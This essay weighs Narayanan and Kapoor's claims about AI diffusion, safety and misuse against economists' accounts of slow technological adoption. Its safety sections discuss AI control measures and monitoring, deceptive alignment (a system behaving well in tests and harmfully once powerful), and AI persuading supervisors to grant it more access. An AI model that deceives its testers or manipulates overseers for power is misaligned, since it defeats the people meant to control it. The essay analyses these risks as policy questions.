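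In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also see dangers in governments adopting AI too quickly or too slowly for their own work. New York City released a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are complex and governments have been slow to offer such a service. If governments move too slowly, private companies may perform basic public functions with less accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who thinks agencies lose legitimacy when their attachment to procedure makes them perform badly. They advise governments to find a balance but do not forecast that governments will.

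Their most recent statement of their position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), is also the most demanding. They write that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. In the same paper, they announced in November that they were founding a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to gather evidence on questions such as how fast AI is diffusing and how likely recursive self-improvement is.

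The changes that Kapoor and colleagues now call for are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 statement that people could remain in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The drastic interventions they opposed then were measures premised on the danger of superintelligence, such as nonproliferation, while the new changes would alter how institutions work. Still, the earlier statement doesn't show how much they think institutions have to change. The phrase "will require" also describes a condition that society may fail to meet, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had already written about policymakers' reluctance to act.

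### The economic claims on the scale

None of the claims in the table is a guarantee. The forecasts about workers also assume that nobody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident about governments adapting than about workers and firms adapting.

| Claim | Who adapts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A growing share of work will consist of controlling AI | Employers and workers | Default |
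| People will move to tasks that machines do not yet do | Workers as a group | Likely |
| People will change how they work with AI, slowly but predictably | Individual users | Likely |
| AI will bring gradual economic growth over decades | Firms and their employees | Likely |
| Clear rules can speed up useful adoption, as with drones | Legislatures and regulators | Achievable |
| Public investment can supply the training and open data that companies will underfund | Governments | Achievable, and not expected from the market |
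| AI can make legal help cheaper if reforms remove three bottlenecks | Legislatures, courts and the legal profession | Achievable, and explicitly not the default |
| Safety nets and taxes should share out the gains | Governments | Achievable; recommended without a prediction |
| Sclerotic institutions such as air traffic control need reform | Public agencies and those who fund them | Achievable at most; "much more uncertain" than changes in user behaviour |

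## What Narayanan and Kapoor say about safety and misuse

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety as largely separate from the economy. They argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. They write that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They are more confident about this than about almost anything they say on workers or governments.

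"Hard" could refer only to the engineering. Someone who says that AI controls are easy to build hasn't predicted that the organisations using AI will bother with them, and AI's safety in practice also depends on whether they do.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they divide the path to disaster into two steps: a very capable system gains power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and people then lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on making powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining power. For example, an accounts department could let an AI system prepare payments without giving it the means to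 send them.

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow many controls from existing fields. One is least privilege, the computer security rule that a system should have only the access it needs. Auditors can also test a system before anyone deploys it, circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor see only a small role for requiring a person to approve every decision. They think that in most settings the person would approve decisions without really checking them, or the product would lose to a less safe competitor.

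If a less safe product can outsell a safer one, competition can lead firms to drop safeguards that work. The long list of controls therefore shows only that safe use of AI is possible. Anyone who thinks it is likely also needs a reason to expect firms to pay for the controls.

### Market pressure

Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason is that errors cost firms money. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results, and its owner decided to close it. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects, and its case was unresolved when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote because it was still facing lawsuits. They think safety helped cause success in this market and wasn't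 merely correlated with it.

That may be right, but regulation also played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and only a regulator can take a licence away. They call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which seems to understate it. The case shows that a market can reward safety when a regulator can remove a dangerous competitor. It also comes from an industry where a failure is usually a visible crash.

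Narayanan and Kapoor describe a less visible failure in the same essay. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals and similar institutions adopt complex models slowly. It also shows that customers can buy a poorly performing product before anyone has found the fault, and a company won't lose customers over a fault that nobody knows about.

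The "natural check" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from the risks of giving AI too much control has the same weakness, because a risk restrains a manager only if she notices it and expects her firm to bear the harm. When both conditions hold, the check needs no new law. The market argument is therefore a claim about what happens by default, and Narayanan and Kapoor limit it by saying that market forces will be enough "in many cases".

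Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a deployer so large that its failure would be a catastrophe. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a mistake could destroy data all over the world, and the company's later bankruptcy would be little comfort. They reply that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and they want policy to keep control of AI decentralised. They do not claim that the market would prevent the catastrophe, so safety in this case depends on what governments do about concentration.

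### Earning trust in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor make their least hedged claim when they discuss the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They answer that nobody would give such a system the opportunity, because it would have to perform reliably in less important decisions long before an organisation let it make important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would fail at that stage, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology" and deny that it is a lucky accident.

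Taken literally, that claim is close to a guarantee, and a single organisation that skipped the early stages would refute it. New York City probably did so with its poorly tested chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the US Department of Government Efficiency used AI in many dubious ways. It is fairer to read them as saying that organisations test systems in stages by default, but that some fail to because they are careless or in a hurry.

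The default seems to hold in medicine. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Many of those uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors have professional reasons for this caution, but Narayanan and Kapoor also credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. So even in medicine, staged trust depends partly on policies that governments and professions adopted long ago.

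The most serious objection to staged trust is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing but harmfully once it has enough power. A good record on small tasks would then be poor evidence of how the system would behave on large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but they still regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

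Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to deception is that the people looking for it have advantages over the system. They can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect lies. If they miss something, financial controls and safety rules remain as barriers to a disaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that the value of examining a system's internals depends on how its developers design it and how much they invest in methods for understanding it. Their answer to deception therefore depends on research that somebody has to fund, while their claim that organisations extend trust in stages does not. A reader could consistently accept that claim and still doubt that organisations' tests can catch a system that is hiding something.

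### Ending a race to the bottom

Companies can sometimes profit by neglecting safety, because consumers can't easily judge how safe a product is and workers can't easily judge how safe a workplace is. The resulting harm falls on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such market failures are common without regulation. Regulators can respond by inspecting firms, making them liable for injuries or requiring labels that inform buyers. Each method shifts some of the cost of the harm back to the company that caused it.

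As a conditional claim, the argument shows only that ending the race is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to expect the regulation to exist. Most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI, and aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. In those sectors, "likely" seems a fair reading. For new products that no regulator covers, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend rules for each sector but don't predict that legislatures will pass them.

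The argument also depends on slow diffusion, so the economic and safety cases are less separate than the guide suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms might adopt AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and they said the adoption rate would remain a key thing to track. If adoption in such tasks sped up, they should become less confident about both regulating accidents and gradual economic change.

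They see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other in the same way, because a country that uses AI carelessly suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear energy. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and local fear of accidents produced a backlash that is generally thought to have held the industry back. Their optimism about arms races does not cover military AI, which they agree is an area of concern but exclude from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and would need a separate study.

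### The social media exception

Social media companies faced market pressure and possible regulation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think neither was enough. The algorithms that fill social media feeds are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. The companies earned more by keeping users' attention, whether or not that was good for the users.

Part of the explanation is that harms from social media, unlike transport accidents, are hard to attribute to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the first decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, so transport, their example of success, began much as social media did.

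Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, but don't estimate how many of each. AI companions look closer to social media, since it would be hard to show that a chatbot caused someone's breakdown. For such products, they recommend gathering evidence early and working out ethical standards before a race begins. Doing so would make successful governance achievable, but the history they describe gives no reason to expect it by default.

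### Can AI out-forecast people?

Narayanan and Kapoor also support their control argument with a claim that is easier to test. They think control is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They believe there are few real tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams, and especially when the teams have simple automated tools.

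Narayanan and Kapoor base the prediction on irreducible error, the mistakes that remain because events are partly random. They think good human forecasters are already near that limit. In their guide, they explain that the limit depends on the available data, such as the quality of polls, and not on human biology. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but they argue that forecasting has a fairly simple structure, so a trained team with modest computing tools can extract almost all the information in the data.

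On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a public contest in which hundreds of entrants estimate the chances of events over about four months. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

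This result is striking, but it matches the prediction only loosely. The questions covered not only politics but also matters such as the price of oil and the spread of a virus. The people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and they compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. Luck can also affect the outcome a lot, since a Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes performances in recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. It was written before the September result by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company.

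A closer match is a test by Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, because it set a trained team against AI, though its questions too ranged beyond geopolitics. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. It combined the forecasts within each team and scored the teams against each other, with zero meaning equal performance. The AI team scored -1.25, slightly worse than the professionals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. Nine of the ten professionals also finished above every individual AI system.

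The trend is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored -20.03. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), announced a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity is consistent with a prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better, because if people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should catch up with them and then stall. If AI keeps pulling ahead of trained teams, both the prediction and the reasoning behind it will be false.

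One version of the claim would be nearly impossible to refute. The guide says that human ability includes the use of AI, and that AI advances may improve both sides of the comparison. But a team allowed to use the best AI forecaster could always tie with it by copying its answer. The original wording avoids this problem by specifying "simple automated tools", so it is the better version to hold Narayanan and Kapoor to. Control depends on whether people can notice when a system's forecast is wrong, which a team that only copies forecasts can't do.

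### Can AI out-persuade people?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This prediction supports the control argument because a system that could persuade anyone to do anything could persuade its supervisors to give it more power.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on AI persuasion. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than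 the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

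AI did meaningfully outperform trained people in these experiments, but the rest of the prediction's wording fits them less well. The opinion studies did not ask anyone to act. The donation study did, but giving a few pence to a respected charity is barely against one's interests. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier study for treating the donation of a £20 bonus to charity as evidence of dangerous persuasion, because people often donate voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the behaviour they measured "low-stakes". The results therefore do not refute the prediction.

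These experiments weaken the reasoning around the claim about persuasion more than the claim itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas. Yet speed and volume seem to explain most of AI's advantage in these experiments. The human debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor did mention "limited patience" as a human weakness in persuasion, but they called it minor.

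The self-interest condition also makes the prediction easier to defend but somewhat less relevant. A manager who gives an AI system access to more of the company's accounts may believe this serves her own interests. The system would only have to persuade her that the access is useful. People in the experiments were poor at detecting false claims. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Someone who can't tell that she is being misled may act against her interests without meaning to.

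This evidence doesn't show that companies can't control AI systems. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger in text for around ten or fifteen minutes, and nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or a machine. A company can require two people to approve new permissions, or forbid the system from discussing permissions. But such rules have to be in place before the conversation starts, and the evidence gives firms more reason to adopt them than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay did.

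### Misuse

Persuasive AI would also be useful to a fraudster. Market pressure and staged trust don't restrain someone who wants to cause harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse. It depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance).

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from a thief after passwords, and the model has no information to distinguish them. In their 2025 essay, they therefore argued that the main defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters and in browsers that block dangerous websites. They also argued that AI often favours defenders, who can use it to search their own systems and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Google, for example, had added language models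 to its tools for finding faults in open-source software.

Slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may take years to buy better security software and train its staff, while a criminal needs only one successful attack. A long diffusion lag could therefore increase the risk by delaying defenders more than attackers.

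Narayanan and Kapoor still make a case for optimism in the reply. For years, programs that find software faults have worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. These programs became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing than attackers do. But they acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Government action could plausibly have reduced the damage.

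Narayanan and Kapoor now say that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This is more cautious than their 2025 essay, where they said that advances in finding vulnerabilities automatically tend to favour defenders. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help, but they expect it to gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind.

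The disclaimers quoted earlier, that the transition will not be "smooth by default" and that defences "are not automatic", come from this discussion of cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to build defences against biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

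Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against misuse can succeed, but they say explicitly that success is not the default. They don't claim that it is likely either, and their explanation of why governments have neglected resilience gives some reason to doubt it. In their view, policymakers can either invest heavily in defences now or have to impose more burdensome and less effective restrictions later. They recommend investing now, but they don't predict which will happen.

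## What economists of slow diffusion say about adaptation

Most economists of slow diffusion deny outright that institutions are bound to adapt, though some come closer than others to predicting that they will. Their views matter here because Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their case from economic history, especially Paul David's account of the electric factory, and may have adopted the economists' beliefs about adaptation along with their examples.

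### Why factories waited for the electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) answered that dynamos, which generate electric current, had once been just as disappointing. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half.

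In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. An owner who only swapped the engine for an electric motor kept all the shafts and belts, so the switch alone brought little benefit. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, many owners considered electric power until about 1910 and chose steam. Others adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, note that owners often added these motors to the equipment they already had.

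The new layouts that eventually raised productivity depended on unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of the change, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

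Owners who waited may have had good reason, because a steam-powered factory that still worked was expensive to scrap and electricity did not become cheap until after about 1914. It became cheap partly because, as David and Wright explain, regulation of electricity companies largely passed from town governments to the states, which made it easier to raise money for large regional networks. They call the electrification of industry "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

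Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by more than 5% a year in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929. It had grown by less than 1% a year over the previous three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

David and Wright also give some of the credit to changes in the labour market. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the supply. By the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. This suited electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production. The immigration laws had little to do with electric motors, so the success of electrification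 was partly a coincidence.

### Three countries with the same motors

David and Wright also compare the United States with Britain and Japan. The table gives their figures for the yearly growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing.

| Country | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–1919) | 5.3% (1919–1929) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–1920) | 4.3% (1920–1930) |
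| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) |

Growth sped up in all three countries, which is some evidence that industry tends to adapt to a technology this useful. But Britain gained much less from electrification. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones but were still less productive.

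One likely reason is schooling. American employers could hire from a growing supply of high school graduates. Few of these graduates had learned anything about electrical machinery, but they could read instructions, do arithmetic and keep adapting to new routines. In Britain, the old apprenticeships were declining and nothing comparable replaced them. The comparison can't settle how much schooling mattered, since Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, but it suggests that having the technology and the power supply is not enough.

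Japan shows that latecomers can have an advantage. Many of its small workshops had never used steam engines, because small ones cost too much to run. They went straight from hand tools to small electric motors. When a Swedish match company drove Japanese matches out of foreign markets in the 1920s, two large Japanese firms expected to take over the home market, but small factories survived by buying German match-making machines and running them on small motors. By 1930 Japan had converted to electric power more fully than the United States, using technology borrowed entirely from abroad.

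### Whether computers had to follow

David and Wright explicitly reject the inference that computers will repeat the history of the dynamo. They think the history shows that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but "that is not the same thing as predicting" that productivity must surge. They write that the path of computers depends on future private actions and public policies. An abstract of David's longer paper on the subject, *Computer and Dynamo*, likewise describes the transition from one technological era to the next as contingent.

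David did make a forecast, though, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). He calls himself a "cautious optimist" and considers it unlikely that American productivity will keep growing as slowly as it had since the 1970s. He thinks a strong recovery "may well" follow, given enough attention to coordinating new technology, new ways of organising work and worker training. He adds that no market mechanism guarantees this and that governments would be foolish simply to wait for it.

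David's strongest claim is that the digital transition "seems destined eventually" to replace or transform much of the older system built around mass production. This could be read as determinism, but a new system can replace an old one without making people better off, and David says in the same passage that a transition's main effects on the economy need not be positive. On the scale used here, he treats the replacement of the old system as close to a default, and a strong recovery in productivity as likely if firms and governments do the work of adapting. Both claims are about adaptation for use, and he says much less about governing the harms of computers.

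American productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s, but the recovery faded after about ten years. This was better than the pessimists expected but short of the sustained surge that David and Wright hoped for. They had already described one way the recovery could disappoint. In the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers displaced single-purpose machines such as word processors. Organisations used the new computers for the jobs that were easiest to fit in, so staff produced more reports and better-looking documents while the structure of the work stayed much the same. Many firms even used powerful desktop computers only as terminals for a central machine, much as factory owners had attached motors to their old shafts.

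David never drew conclusions about today's AI. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reported in an appreciation of his work that he died at 87, only weeks after most people had first heard of ChatGPT. Anyone who cites his history of the dynamo for a forecast about AI is adding the assumption that the two technologies are similar enough. David himself warned against inferring the future from that history.

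### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, propose a mechanism for the delay and apply it to AI. To use a general-purpose technology well, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and work out new products. These are investments, because they cost money now and pay off later, but official statistics mostly leave them out because a better way of organising a warehouse is harder to measure than a forklift truck.

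Suppose a firm sells £100 worth of goods a year, then takes a tenth of its staff off their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Its sales fall to £90. Statisticians see the same staff and machines producing less, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. They don't count the redesign the staff also produced, which is worth, say, £10. The next year everyone returns to normal work, and the redesign helps them sell £105 worth. The statisticians now record a rise of nearly 17%. But part of that output comes from the redesign, an asset they never counted, so they now overstate the firm's productivity, having understated it the year before.

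Across a whole economy, measured productivity growth would first fall below true growth and then rise above it, with the measurement error roughly following a J shape. True productivity may be rising, falling or flat during this time. Once firms settle into a steady rate of investment, the error in the growth rate disappears, even if some of their investment is still not measured.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate what the statistics miss. In their model, a firm's value is the sum of its assets, each multiplied by what a unit of it is worth to the firm. If investors value firms at three extra dollars for each extra dollar of computers, the other two dollars presumably reflect the cost of installing the computers and the value of the training and reorganisation that accompanied them. The method assumes that share prices are right, so it would overstate the value of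 reorganisation during a bubble.

In the journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure, after adjusting for investments connected with computer hardware and software. This large correction comes from earlier kinds of computing. A revised abstract by Brynjolfsson and colleagues describes AI's effects on measured productivity as "small but growing".

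In the model, measured productivity rises later only because reorganisation creates an asset that keeps producing. If a firm pays for a redesign that fails, its measured productivity dips and no such asset raises it afterwards. So a dip in the statistics cannot show that a recovery is coming, because useful investment, wasted investment or something else may have caused it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect AI to raise growth significantly after a lag, "as other GPTs [general-purpose technologies] have". But they base this on the history of other technologies and on their judgment that AI belongs in the same class. They claim that adaptation for use is likely, and they state this more carefully in the mathematics than in the surrounding prose.

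In February 2026 Brynjolfsson went further in the *Financial Times*, citing an estimated 2.7% rise in US labour productivity in 2025, almost double the average of the previous decade, as a sign that the economy was moving from investing in AI to harvesting the benefits. One good year is weak evidence, since labour productivity also varies with the business cycle. In his own model, official figures should also overstate productivity growth during this harvest, which is another reason for caution.

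None of this concerns who gets the benefits. A share price reflects what shareholders expect to receive, so a firm could go through all of the rising part of the J-curve while its workers gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a national example, "Engels' Pause" in the British industrial revolution, when capital accumulated and industry innovated for half a century while wages stagnated. An economist could count that period as successful adaptation for use.

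### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is much less hopeful about the size of the benefits. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024, he begins with single tasks, such as drafting a letter or answering a customer's complaint. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how small improvements add up. If AI's only effect is to make existing tasks cheaper, then:

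gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving per task

Acemoglu starts with an estimate that AI could help with or perform about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Based on research on computer vision, he assumes that using AI will be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then averages the results of two experiments to estimate a saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work, so the total cost of each task falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years.

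He considers even this too high. The experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, but much of the work AI might do next, such as diagnosing the cause of a persistent cough, is harder. Allowing for that, he lowers his estimate to about 0.53%, or roughly 0.05% a year, the rate given in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The same article gives his estimate for gross domestic product (GDP) as a gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. GDP rises more than productivity because firms also buy more equipment.

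Slow adoption is only part of the calculation behind these figures, which people often cite as evidence of slow diffusion. If firms used AI for every exposed task at once, the formula would still give a gain of 2.9%, because the saving on each task is modest. A reader who thinks AI will soon do more tasks, or do them much more cheaply, can reject the estimate without disagreeing about how quickly firms adopt technology. The formula also excludes scientific discoveries and entirely new products, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years.

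Other economists put different numbers into much the same formula. Later in 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel drew on a wider set of studies and reached a median of about 0.7 percentage points of additional productivity growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's rate. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from conversations with its own model that AI could add 1.8 points a year to US labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted it within a decade. A few months later it cut the estimate to about one point to allow for tasks at which the model fails. Anthropic sells the model, and its figures aren't directly comparable with Acemoglu's because labour productivity is a different measure from his. The journal version of Acemoglu's paper, published in 2025, kept the 0.66% figure, which is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 and early 2024 would do.

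### Slow change without optimism

Acemoglu expects AI to change the economy slowly, but he still worries about its effects. In the same paper, he finds no sign that AI will reduce wage inequality and expects it to widen the gap between income from capital and from work. He also warns that some of the new tasks AI creates may be harmful. For example, a firm that pays people to design more manipulative advertising adds to GDP but leaves the public worse off.

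Automation that raises productivity only slightly can even leave workers worse off. When a machine is far better than the people it replaces, prices fall, customers have more to spend, and some of that spending creates jobs elsewhere. A machine that is only slightly better puts the same people out of work with little of this benefit. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this second kind "so-so" automation. Self-checkout tills are an example, since they mostly move the cashier's work to the customer. If AI turned out like that, its modest effect on productivity would be part of the reason it harmed workers.

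New work in which people have an advantage could offset such losses. In the MIT article, Acemoglu asks where generative AI's new tasks for humans will come from, and answers "I don't think we know those yet". Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar movement of workers into new tasks, which they expect to happen. Acemoglu accepts that it has happened before but is not confident that it will happen again.

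In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both of MIT, use history to argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages are sure to rise when a technology makes firms more productive. They argue that wages rise only if the technology makes workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Both conditions depend on choices, including which machines engineers build and whether the law lets workers organise.

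One of their cases is the medieval mill. In late twelfth-century Suffolk, a dean named Herbert built a windmill that worked well, but the abbot of Bury St Edmunds, whose own mills stood to lose business, forced him to take it down. As long as abbots and lords could decide who milled grain, cheaper milling did little for the peasants who had to pay for it.

Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is British industrialisation. For decades, factory workers worked longer hours while their wages hardly rose. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, when railways and newer industries created demand for workers, and when people won the right to form unions and, gradually, to vote. Acemoglu and Johnson call this sort of organised opposition countervailing power, and they doubt that the owners of new technology will share the gains without it.

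They therefore think governance can adapt, but that the outlook under present policies is poor. They propose taxing digital advertising, breaking up the largest technology companies and ending tax rules that favour machines over workers. Someone who shares Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effects might still consider these measures urgent, so believing in slow diffusion does not by itself commit anyone to optimism about institutions. Optimists need another reason for their confidence, such as a more favourable reading of the same history.

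### Autor on middle-class jobs

David Autor, another MIT economist, describes a better outcome than Acemoglu does. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that AI could, if people use it well, help more people do work that now requires elite training. He says explicitly that this is a possibility, not a forecast.

His model is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which only doctors used to do in the United States. Nurses campaigned for the profession, universities set up courses, and state legislatures had to change the rules over the objections of doctors' associations. Better information technology helped, but it did not create the profession. If AI further improved the support nurses have in making decisions, they could take on more of doctors' work only where the law allowed it.

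On the scale, this is an "achievable" claim with the required steps partly specified. Autor also says that removing tasks from a job can help or hurt the people who do it. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson, a computer scientist and economist, studied American occupations over four decades. When automation removed the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work demanded more expertise, so pay tended to rise while fewer people qualified. Pay tended to fall when automation removed the expert parts, and more people could do the job. A forecast that AI will "change" an occupation is therefore almost useless to the people in it unless it specifies which tasks will be automated.

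In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that AI could create new kinds of work that rely on human expertise, but that companies left to themselves will put too much effort into automation. They recommend policies to redirect that effort. Acemoglu and Johnson are known mainly as critics of the technology industry, and Autor as a relative optimist. They could write the paper together without agreeing on what is likely because they agree on what is achievable.

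### Why some countries adapt better

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies than from inventing the most important new products. He says this spread takes decades and depends heavily on "skill infrastructure", the schools, universities and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

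Ding argues, for example, that the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it was better at spreading machine tools and mechanised production across many industries. Germany led in the science-based chemical industry in the late nineteenth century and had more great scientists than the United States, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers. Elsewhere he uses the Soviet Union as a warning, because its scientific achievements led outsiders to overestimate it when it was much worse at getting new technology into everyday use.

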